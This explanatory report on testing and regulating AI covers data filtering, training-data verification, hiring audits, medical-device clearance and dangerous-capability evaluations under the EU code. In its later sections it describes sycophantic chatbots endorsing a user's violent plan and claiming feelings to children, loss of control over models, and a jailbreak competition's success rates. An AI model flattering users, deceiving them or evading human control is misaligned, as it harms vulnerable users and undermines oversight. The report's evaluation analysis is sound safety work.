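Later experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. When they deleted whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Deleting just the medical words and phrases lowered that fraction to less than 1/7,000. This method also keeps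 the harmless parts of a document, though it slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology.

The main dispute is over how long the protection lasts once a developer publishes a model's weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filtering with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that the data would be the main obstacle, since the dataset and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to create.

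That obstacle is much smaller when the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but left them about as good with others. Further training on the missing proteins, most of which are in public databases, restored the lost ability for at most about $80.

Retraining a filtered language model can be quick too. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. Training the model to suppress the subject raised this to about 2.1 million tokens, which is still very little. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured answers to questions, but they are still a good reason not to accept filtering as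 the only safeguard for an openly released model. Filtering is more useful for a model whose weights stay private, because the company can control retraining and block dangerous searches.

Filtering seems to be better at keeping facts out of a model than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a habit such as rudeness almost anywhere. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image models still produced some unsafe pictures after their developers removed every training image labelled unsafe, and further training on only safe pictures made the problem worse.

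Adding good examples may change a model's tendencies more than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added artificial documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training data. The share of misaligned answers on one set of questions fell from 45% to 9%, a much larger improvement than from filtering alone. A rule that covers only what developers remove would not apply to this method.

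*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the removal of skills that serve both attackers and defenders, such as hacking, as an open question. It also notes that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, the safety-filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but gives no amounts.

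A regulator could require developers to report how much data their filter removed and how it performed on a labelled sample. Suppose a filter catches 950 of 1,000 dangerous documents and wrongly removes 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. At those rates, filtering a dataset of 1 million dangerous documents and 1 billion harmless ones would leave 50,000 dangerous documents in and delete 20 million harmless ones. Officials could use these figures to judge whether the filter removes enough dangerous material to justify the loss of harmless material.

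### Verifying which data a developer used

All these checks depend on the inspector seeing the data the developer actually used. A finished model is little help in confirming this, because it stores patterns rather than a list of documents, and the same passage may appear in several datasets. Shen and colleagues point out that no one can tell from a model whether people consented to the use of their data, either.

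Researchers can estimate whether a document was in the training data by measuring how well the model predicts it. Models tend to predict text they trained on better than new text, but they also predict ordinary phrases well. Suppose a test flags 60% of the documents a model trained on and 5% of the others, and an inspector runs it on 10,000 documents, of which the developer used 100. It would flag 60 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so about 89% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

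Such tests are more useful for confirming a disclosure than for finding what a developer left out. If a developer discloses nine datasets, an inspector can compare how well the model predicts them with how well it predicts similar text it wasn't trained on. To find an undisclosed tenth dataset, the inspector has to guess what it is. Shen and colleagues consider it very difficult to verify that a developer has reported all its data.

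Research on proof of training offers a stronger check if the developer prepares for it during training. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records which data it used between copies. It gives the regulator a hash of each record, so that the developer can't secretly change the records later. An inspector then picks some of the intervals between copies at random, repeats the training with the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

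Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the developer used a large amount of undeclared data in 20 of them. An inspector who repeats 50 intervals has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20. If the developer hid the data in a single interval, the chance is 5%.

Repeating 50 intervals takes 5% of the original computing power, which is expensive for a frontier model. Small differences between chips can prevent an exact match, and a few hidden documents may change the weights too little to stand out, so the method is better at detecting a large undeclared dataset than a handful of illegal files. The developer must keep the right records from the start, so a regulator that wants to use the method has to tell the developer before training begins.

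## Testing tools with a defined use

Testers can judge a tool that has one job without knowing how it works inside. They give it cases like those it will handle in use and count its mistakes. Rules for hiring tools and medical devices already rely on such tests, but they differ on what to measure and on whether a tool can fail the test.

### From a claim to a pass mark

A developer should start with a claim that a test could prove wrong, such as "our screener passes at least 90% of qualified applicants for warehouse jobs, in every group". "Our screener is fair" is too vague to test. Lin and colleagues suggest that evaluators write down an "evaluation contract" before they interpret any data. The contract would state the ability in question, the outcome they measure, the conditions the claim covers and what they compare the tool with.

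A tool has to be tested on the outcome people care about. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used American risk score that was supposed to find patients who needed extra care but actually predicted their health spending. Black patients with poor access to care had spent less, so the score steered them away from the extra care. It would still have done well on a test of how accurately it predicted spending.

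The test cases should also resemble those the tool will handle in use. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) tested six commercial language models on 150 messages written in the style of Nigerian banks, financial apps and fraudsters. Several models labelled most of the legitimate messages as suspicious or fraudulent. The usual safety benchmarks would not have revealed this because they contain no Nigerian bank messages. The test set was small and inexpensive, but a local expert had to check the labels because some genuine bank messages look odd to an outsider.

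Epic, a supplier of patient-record software, made a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had passed internal tests, but when outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all stays, as Bellibatlu and colleagues recount. Epic later revised it.

Whether a tool looks fair can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose a tool screens 2,000 people for a disease that is more common in old age.

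| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Cases the tool finds | 160 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| False alarms | 80 (10% of healthy people) | 95 (10% of healthy people) |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 30% |

The tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, yet an alarm is much less likely to be right for a younger patient. Better programming wouldn't remove this difference, because when a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect tool generally can't equalise both its error rates and the share of its alarms that are right. A regulator therefore has to say which measure counts. The share of cases found probably matters most if a missed case is deadly, while the share of alarms that are right matters more if an alarm leads straight to surgery.

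A pass mark needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a tumour detector must find at least 80% of tumours. If it finds 85 in 100 patients with tumours, it scores 85%, but the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 76% to 91%, so the tool may or may not meet the standard. If it finds 340 out of 400, the score is the same, but the interval narrows to about 81% to 88%, and the tool passes.

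Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The regulator still has to decide whether a tool with an inconclusive result may be sold. If it may, the developer gains from running a small test, which is more likely to be inconclusive. Requiring the developer to prove that the tool is good gives it a reason to pay for a larger test.

Reporting results by group requires even larger tests. Ten patient groups with 400 tumour cases each would take 4,000 cases, and rare groups may not have 400. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a detector works equally well for 20 groups, and each group's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will wrongly appear different. Standard statistical corrections deal with this, but they make real differences harder to confirm.

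The extra work is often worth it. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried their method on a model built from 99,492 American hospital records of people with diabetes, and found two problems that a single accuracy figure would not have shown. The model's ability to rank patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, differed by 0.26 between patient groups. Moving the cut-off for an alert also changed up to 49% of its decisions. But its outputs barely changed when the researchers recorded the same facts in a different way.

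### A hiring audit in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have the tool independently audited every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

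The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Suppose it selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women:

- Selection rate for men: 300 / 1,000 = 30%.
- Selection rate for women: 210 / 1,000 = 21%.
- Impact ratio for women: 21% / 30% = 0.70.

This is below the warning threshold of 0.80, which American employment lawyers call the four-fifths rule. The tool would have had to select 240 women to reach it. But Local Law 144 requires only that the employer report the ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

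Even with 2,000 applicants, the ratio's 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.82. The employer can be confident that the tool selects women less often than men, but not quite confident that the true ratio is below 0.80.

Estimates for small groups are much less precise. Suppose 20 of the applicants are Native American and the tool selects 4 of them. Their selection rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 44%. If the most successful racial group has a rate of 30%, the impact ratio is 0.67, but the true ratio could be anything from about 0.2 (severe discrimination) to 1.5 (a large advantage). The result supports no conclusion, and reporting the 0.67 without this range would mislead readers.

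The city lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. That rule covers the 20 applicants here, who are 1% of 2,000, but a percentage is the wrong kind of limit. An auditor would have to include a group of 20 among 500 applicants, because it makes up 4% of the data, but could leave out a group of 1,900 among 100,000, even though that is enough people to measure the group's selection rate to within about 2 percentage points.

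Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median. Suppose 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women do, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, 130 men and 70 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.54, but the required audit wouldn't include that figure.

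The law also lets employers pool their data with other users of the same tool, even if those users were hiring for different kinds of job. As in the earlier warehouse example, pooling can hide a low ratio for one of the jobs.

An impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks good applicants, either. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 in a large audit. To find out whether the résumé screener identifies good warehouse workers, the employer would have to compare its scores with a measure such as later job performance, which Local Law 144 doesn't require.

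### Which employers published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

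These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If an employer gives the screener's score 34% of the weight, and the interview and past experience 33% each, the law covers the tool. Moving one percentage point from the score to the interview would exempt it, although applicants would hardly notice the difference.

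Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Another had published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool is exempt, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

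The published results also look too good to be typical. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.80, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began to search. Most likely, employers with bad results keep them private, though the data can't prove it.

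Employers have a reason to decide that the rule doesn't cover them. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.70 could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. If companies must publish incriminating numbers but can decide for themselves whether they are covered, the numbers they publish will mostly be favorable.

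### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department in charge reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

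The department took the names of those 32 companies from lists of companies that had already published audits. Even a perfect review of them would have missed the larger problem of employers that wrongly considered themselves exempt.

The department relied mainly on complaints, which were extremely rare. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better telephone service would help only a little, because most applicants don't know that software rejected them, let alone whether the employer gave the software's score more weight than the interview.

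*Null Compliance* had faulted the law for giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found that the law does allow such investigations, but that the department rarely conducted any. The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those for better reviews of published audits and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt note that it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Their firm sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

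Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The city could also require every large employer to file a short statement of which tools it uses and why it thinks each one is or isn't covered, so that officials could check claims of exemption.

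### The dispute over the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines help employers apply the law on "disparate impact", under which a hiring practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes one group, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. An employer can still defend a practice with a low ratio by showing that it is related to the job.

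The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The department argues that the guidelines push employers to discriminate to even out their numbers. This argument has some merit, because the employer in the example could raise its ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 by passing 30 more women at random. That would not improve the tool, and the employer would have chosen people by sex.

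Supporters of the rule can answer that it was meant to start an investigation rather than set a quota. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 can look for the cause, such as a requirement for unbroken employment that excludes many mothers and doesn't predict who does the job well. Dropping that requirement would raise the ratio and improve the tool.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also plans to withdraw the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. These moves change federal enforcement more than the law. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, points out that the opinion doesn't bind federal courts, that applicants can still sue, and that states including New York, New Jersey and Illinois have recently strengthened their own rules on disparate impact. New York City's audits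 don't depend on the guidelines, because the city requires audits to report the ratio but not to meet the threshold. Readers of those audits would, however, lose the official benchmark for judging whether a score such as 0.70 is bad.

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA, unlike New York City, can keep a tool off the market. Most AI devices reach patients through 510(k) clearance. The developer picks an older device legally on sale, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the developer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

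When no suitable predicate exists, the developer of a low- or moderate-risk device can apply through the De Novo route, and later devices can use that device as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the developer must prove safety and effectiveness directly.

Clearance by similarity saves money and time. If doctors have used one tumour detector safely for years, a competitor with nearly the same function shouldn't have to repeat every study. But a device can be cleared this way without anyone testing whether it benefits patients. Small losses can also add up. Suppose the original device finds 85% of tumours, and each of five successors is compared with the device before it and finds two percentage points fewer. If the FDA accepts each gap as too small to matter, it will clear a fifth successor that finds only 75%.

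AI devices are also harder to regulate because developers want to keep retraining them. The FDA addresses this with a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews along with the device. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. The maker of the tumour detector might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new scanners, and promise to release an update only if the detector still finds at least 85% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If the FDA accepted the plan, the maker could release those updates without a new application. Adapting the detector for children would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

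The value of such a plan depends on its test data. If the developer tries 20 updates on the same 400 scans and releases the one with the best score, that score is partly due to luck. The plan should therefore require new test cases from time to time.

The public learns about cleared devices mainly from short summaries, and these leave out a great deal. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a study published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023:

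| Information | Devices whose summary left it out |
|---|---|
| Design of the study that tested the device | 47% |
| Number of cases in the training data | 53% |
| Demographic details of the patients | 96% |

Only six devices reported results from a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the tool. FDA reviewers see the full application, which may include work that the summary leaves out. But a hospital with many elderly patients usually can't tell from the summary whether anyone tested the device on people like them.

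The same study found that companies had recalled 40 of the 691 devices, or 5.8%, mostly because of software problems. Another 2025 study in the same journal, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that more testing beforehand might have caught some of the faults. But recalls are a rough guide to safety. A company that monitors its device closely may recall it more often than a careless one, and a detector that misses tumours in one group of patients may never be recalled if nobody notices the errors.

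### Conformity assessment in Europe

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, but for most listed uses, including hiring, the developer does the assessment itself. The résumé firm would check its own quality-management system, compare its technical file with the Act's requirements and confirm that it built the screener as the file describes. It would then sign a declaration that the tool complies and add the CE mark. Outside bodies assess AI in many medical devices and some biometric tools.

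The assessment is broader than New York City's audit. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, list the areas it covers: risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They worked with staff at an Italian bank to turn these into questions that the maker of a hiring tool could answer. Their imaginary tool extracts facts from a résumé, compares them with the job description, scores the applicant and draws up a shortlist. It uses another company's general-purpose model.

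That last feature is the hard part, because the maker of the hiring tool has to assess the whole tool while knowing little about the underlying model. It can still test the finished screener on real applications, which provides the most important evidence. But it can't easily explain the errors it finds, and its results go out of date if the supplier replaces the model. The maker could protect itself with a contract that fixes the model version or requires notice of changes, if the supplier agrees.

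The Act doesn't say how many applicants to test or what error rate is too high. Uduimoh and colleagues observe that it sets broad categories of evaluation but leaves the content to others. Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them on subjects such as risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and quality management. Once the Commission formally recognises a standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirement in the Act. The bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

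Even finished standards are unlikely to give every tool a numerical pass mark. A general standard can require developers to choose measures in advance, test each relevant group and report the uncertainty, but it can't sensibly set one acceptable error rate for both a résumé screener and a tumour detector. In a self-assessment, the developer will normally decide what error rate is acceptable. Regulators could limit that choice by publishing expected ranges for common uses, starting with hiring and credit.

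### When a passed test protects a poor tool

Critics worry that a company will use a good audit result to defend a discriminatory tool, a defense it would not have without the audit. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 can show it to a rejected applicant, a journalist or a judge, even if the tool discriminates in the jobs the applicant wanted. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports Stanford research that found this pattern.

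Developers can also adjust a tool to pass the test without fixing the problem. Once they know auditors compare median scores, they can adjust the tool until the median looks right and leave the top of the ranking unchanged. Officials with limited time may then turn their attention to companies without an audit, although a tool with a misleading audit can do just as much harm.

One reply is that these are mostly faults of a particular test. A city could require separate ratios for each type of job, calculated at the employer's actual cut-off, which would expose both problems. There is also some evidence that testing leads companies to improve. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Raji and Buolamwini, which found that companies fixed biased commercial AI products after researchers publicly named them. But those researchers chose their own tests and published the bad results, whereas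 employers in New York City have considerable control over whether anyone sees their results.

How much passing a test protects a company also depends on the legal effect of passing. Local Law 144 gives an employer no immunity, so a rejected applicant can still sue and use the published figures as evidence. FDA clearance and the CE mark carry more weight, because buyers reasonably take them as a sign that a device works. For those tools, a regulator could require the developer to state alongside the mark which patients or applicants it tested, how many there were, and which groups were too small to judge. A hospital would then see, for example, that a tumour detector had passed for adults under 75 but that nobody yet knew how well it worked for older patients.

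## Testing general-purpose models

A tumour detector reads scans, so its testers know what to show it and what counts as a mistake. Testers of a general-purpose model have no defined set of cases to work from, because the same model may correct a pupil's essay, write a company's payroll software, comfort someone who can't sleep and answer a criminal's questions. An error rate of 2% means little unless the tester says which use it was measured on.

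The harm a model can do also depends on the tools it can use. A model that only produces text can explain a flaw in a server's software, while the same model with access to a command line can attack the server. Testers can't try every combination of user, request and tool, so they usually start with a harm they want to rule out and design a test for it.

### From a named harm to a threshold

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help with cyberattacks. "Cyber risk" covers everything from a stolen password to a national blackout, so the developer has to name a more specific harm. It decides to test whether the model enables a person with basic computing skills to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records.

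The next step is to describe how the harm would happen. The attacker has to find a weak point, exploit it, move through the network and lock the files. If criminals can already buy software that locks files, a model that helps with that stage adds little danger. If unskilled attackers usually get stuck trying to exploit the weak point, the tests should focus on that stage.

The developer can't attack a real hospital, so it needs tasks that represent the difficult stage. It might set up 50 isolated servers with known flaws and count how many the model breaks into. It could also run a human uplift study, which measures how much the model helps people. Suppose 20 volunteers with basic skills get the model and 11 succeed, while 4 of another 20 succeed with only a search engine. The difference is 35 percentage points, but with so few volunteers the true difference could be anywhere from about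 7 to 63 points.

Testers then have to try hard to draw out the ability, a process specialists call elicitation. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may score zero even if it has the skill. OpenAI therefore lists refusals among the effects that evaluators should check for and report. Testers can get around refusals by using a version of the model without safeguards. They can also give it an attacker's tools and let it try repeatedly. A model that breaks into a server on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

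In the example, the model breaks into 6 of the 50 servers (12%) with one attempt per server and no special tools. With good tools and five attempts, it breaks into 16 (32%). A determined attacker would take the extra attempts, so 32% is the better estimate of the danger.

The developer should have set a threshold before seeing either number. Suppose it had decided that a model able to break into 40% of the servers would be too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. It should add those safeguards at a lower score, because attackers may build better tools after release and the testers may have overlooked a technique. If scores for earlier models rose by about 10 percentage points in the year after release, the developer should leave a margin of that size and add the safeguards at 30%, so this model, at 32%, would need them.

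### The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these steps into commitments. It applies only to models with systemic risk.

| Step | What signatories promise |
|---|---|
| Name the harm | Assess four specified risks, and search systematically for others |
| Describe how it would come about | Write scenarios for each risk and model the paths that lead to harm |
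| Choose tasks | Use state-of-the-art tests that suit the model and the risk, plus open-ended testing to find surprises |
| Draw out the ability | Match the skill of likely attackers and the tools that ordinary users will have |
| Set a threshold | Define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Leave a margin | Allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in ability and safeguards that fail |

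The four specified risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The chapter also requires test results to be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Testers need enough computing power, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which the chapter suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. This minimum could discourage a company in a hurry to release from giving its testers only a week.

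Developers report the results to the AI Office, with at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model did in each relevant test. Officials can check these for mistakes that the score doesn't show, such as a broken tool that made the model fail. But if a broken tool spoiled 10% of the runs, five examples would include a spoiled run only 41% of the time, while 50 would include one more than 99% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

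According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it must show compliance another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

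CSET considers the safety chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. METR (2025) has made compliance easier by publishing a free template for a safety framework, with sections on risk identification, analysis and acceptance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' elicitation methods with the code's requirements. The developers' methods include setting flexible limits on how much text a model may produce during a hacking task, and scoring the best of five attempts.

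The code requires each tier to be measurable, but it still lets developers set the most important number, which is how dangerous a model has to be to reach that tier. Developers may also express their overall estimate of a risk in words such as "moderate", which two companies could understand differently.

Signatories can also do less testing if a model is no more capable than a "safe reference model" and doesn't create materially different risks. This saves money on minor updates. But the reference can be a model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A model may therefore avoid outside testing because it resembles an older one that never went through the code's full process. Clearing medical devices because they are similar to older ones has the same weakness.

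### Chatbots that agree too much

Most of the code's specified risks involve an attacker or a disaster. A chatbot can also harm an ordinary user by agreeing with everything they say. In a letter dated 9 December 2025, American state attorneys general asked AI companies to deal with "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) reports that the letter involved 42 attorneys general and 13 companies. The incidents that prompted it included teenagers' suicides and hospital admissions for psychosis.

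Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) explains that a sycophantic model single-mindedly pursues human approval. It also reports the letter's legal argument that state laws already require companies to warn users of risks and forbid them to market defective products. California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* gives some of the letter's examples. One chatbot supported a user's idea of shooting up a factory, and others, talking to children, claimed to be real and to feel abandoned.

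The attorneys general wanted "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" before release, according to Storyboard18. A developer can't tell from that phrase how many conversations to test or how many failures are too many. With some changes, the testing steps used for cyberattacks can supply most of the missing details.

Suppose the harm is that a chatbot strengthens a user's false belief that the neighbours are sending coded messages through the television. Testers write a scenario in which the user mentions the idea casually, becomes more certain over 40 messages and then asks whether to confront the neighbours. They define failure as a reply that treats the belief as true or encourages the confrontation. Then they simulate thousands of these conversations, varying the user's age, mood and writing style.

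In the hospital example, testers imitate a skilled attacker trying to get round the safeguards, to find out whether the model can ever do the task. A user with a delusion isn't trying to get round the safeguards, so testers have to imitate ordinary people, use the product with its normal safeguards, and measure how often it fails. The conversations also need to be realistically long, because a chatbot that answers the first message sensibly may go along with the delusion by the fortieth.

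The European code partly covers this harm. Signatories have to consider public mental health when they look for systemic risks, but it isn't one of the four risks they must always assess. A developer could decide the problem is too limited to count as systemic. The attorneys general, by contrast, can sue over harm to individual users.

### Why 3,000 clean tests are not enough

A chatbot may fail very rarely and still harm many people, because so many people use it. Suppose testers run 3,000 simulated conversations and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is:

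(1 − p)^3,000

If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of this size has about a 5% chance of finding no failures, so a clean result can't rule out that rate with 95% confidence. In general, the highest plausible rate at that confidence level after a clean test is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at a million uses |
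|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 1 |

The true number could be much lower, or even zero, but a developer that reports "no failures in 3,000 tests" has not shown that it is. The same arithmetic is why Lin and colleagues think comparisons of severe self-driving crashes need hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

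Larger tests are possible because software can simulate conversations cheaply. At 50 cents each, 3,000 conversations cost $1,500 and 3 million cost $1.5 million. Judging the conversations is harder. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and an AI grader wrongly flags 1% of the good conversations, a test of 3,000 would contain about 3 real failures and 30 false alarms. A person would have to read every flagged conversation to tell them apart. The grader may also miss some real failures, and reading only the flagged conversations would not reveal them.

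Testers can run fewer conversations if they concentrate on situations where failures are likely. Suppose 1 in 500 conversations involves a user with signs of delusion. A chatbot with a million conversations a day has 2,000 of these. If testers simulate 3,000 such conversations and see no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is again 1 in 1,000, but this now means at most 2 failures a day instead of 1,000. The calculation works only if the test conversations resemble the real ones, and it doesn't cover failures in other kinds of conversation.

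The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers write 30 scripts and run each one 100 times, they have 3,000 runs but only 30 situations. If 1 in 50 possible situations reliably causes a failure, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 scripts contains one. A regulator should therefore ask how many different situations a developer tested, as well as how many runs it did.

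A low failure rate is even less reassuring for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, includes the results of a November 2026 competition to get around models' safeguards. The most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed on 0.3% of attempts, and the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, failed on 11.4%. At 0.3%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 26% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts would raise it to 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from what failed, but a developer still shouldn't treat 0.3% as close to zero.

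### Whether a test measures what it claims

Even a very large test is useless if it measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A multiple-choice quiz on computer security has poor construct validity as a test of hacking, because a model could know the terms without being able to break into anything, or the reverse.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The reviewers looked at how well the benchmarks' creators had justified the link between the tasks and the ability they were meant to measure. They concluded that the science of evaluating language models is at an early stage and urgently needs shared standards. They warn that weak links can lead to policies without robust evidence behind them.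 They also published a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

Developers can also claim too much based on a good benchmark. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives the example of GPQA, a respected set of science questions whose results people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning. It suggests that policymakers ask what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The two don't match if a developer uses a low quiz score to claim that its model can't help someone attack a hospital.

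*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should give similar rankings (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should give different ones (discriminant validity). Suppose researchers give 40 models two tests of bias and one of general knowledge. If scores on the two bias tests correlate at only 0.2 with each other, but each correlates at 0.7 with scores on the general knowledge test, the bias tests are probably measuring capability rather than bias. A regulator who used either bias test would reward the most capable models.

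*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark like any other product that can go wrong. Its method, BenchRisk, lists ways a benchmark can mislead people and steps that make this less likely. The Stanford AIMS Lab's project page gives totals of 57 failure modes and 196 remedies, and shows reliability scores for 26 benchmarks. An agency without its own test designers could use such a list to question a developer's methods.

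Another problem is contamination, which occurs when the test questions or their answers were in the training data. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 300 of them were on websites that the developer crawled for training data. If the model gets 60% of the new questions right and 98% of the ones it has already seen, its overall score is 71%, which overstates its ability by 11 percentage points.

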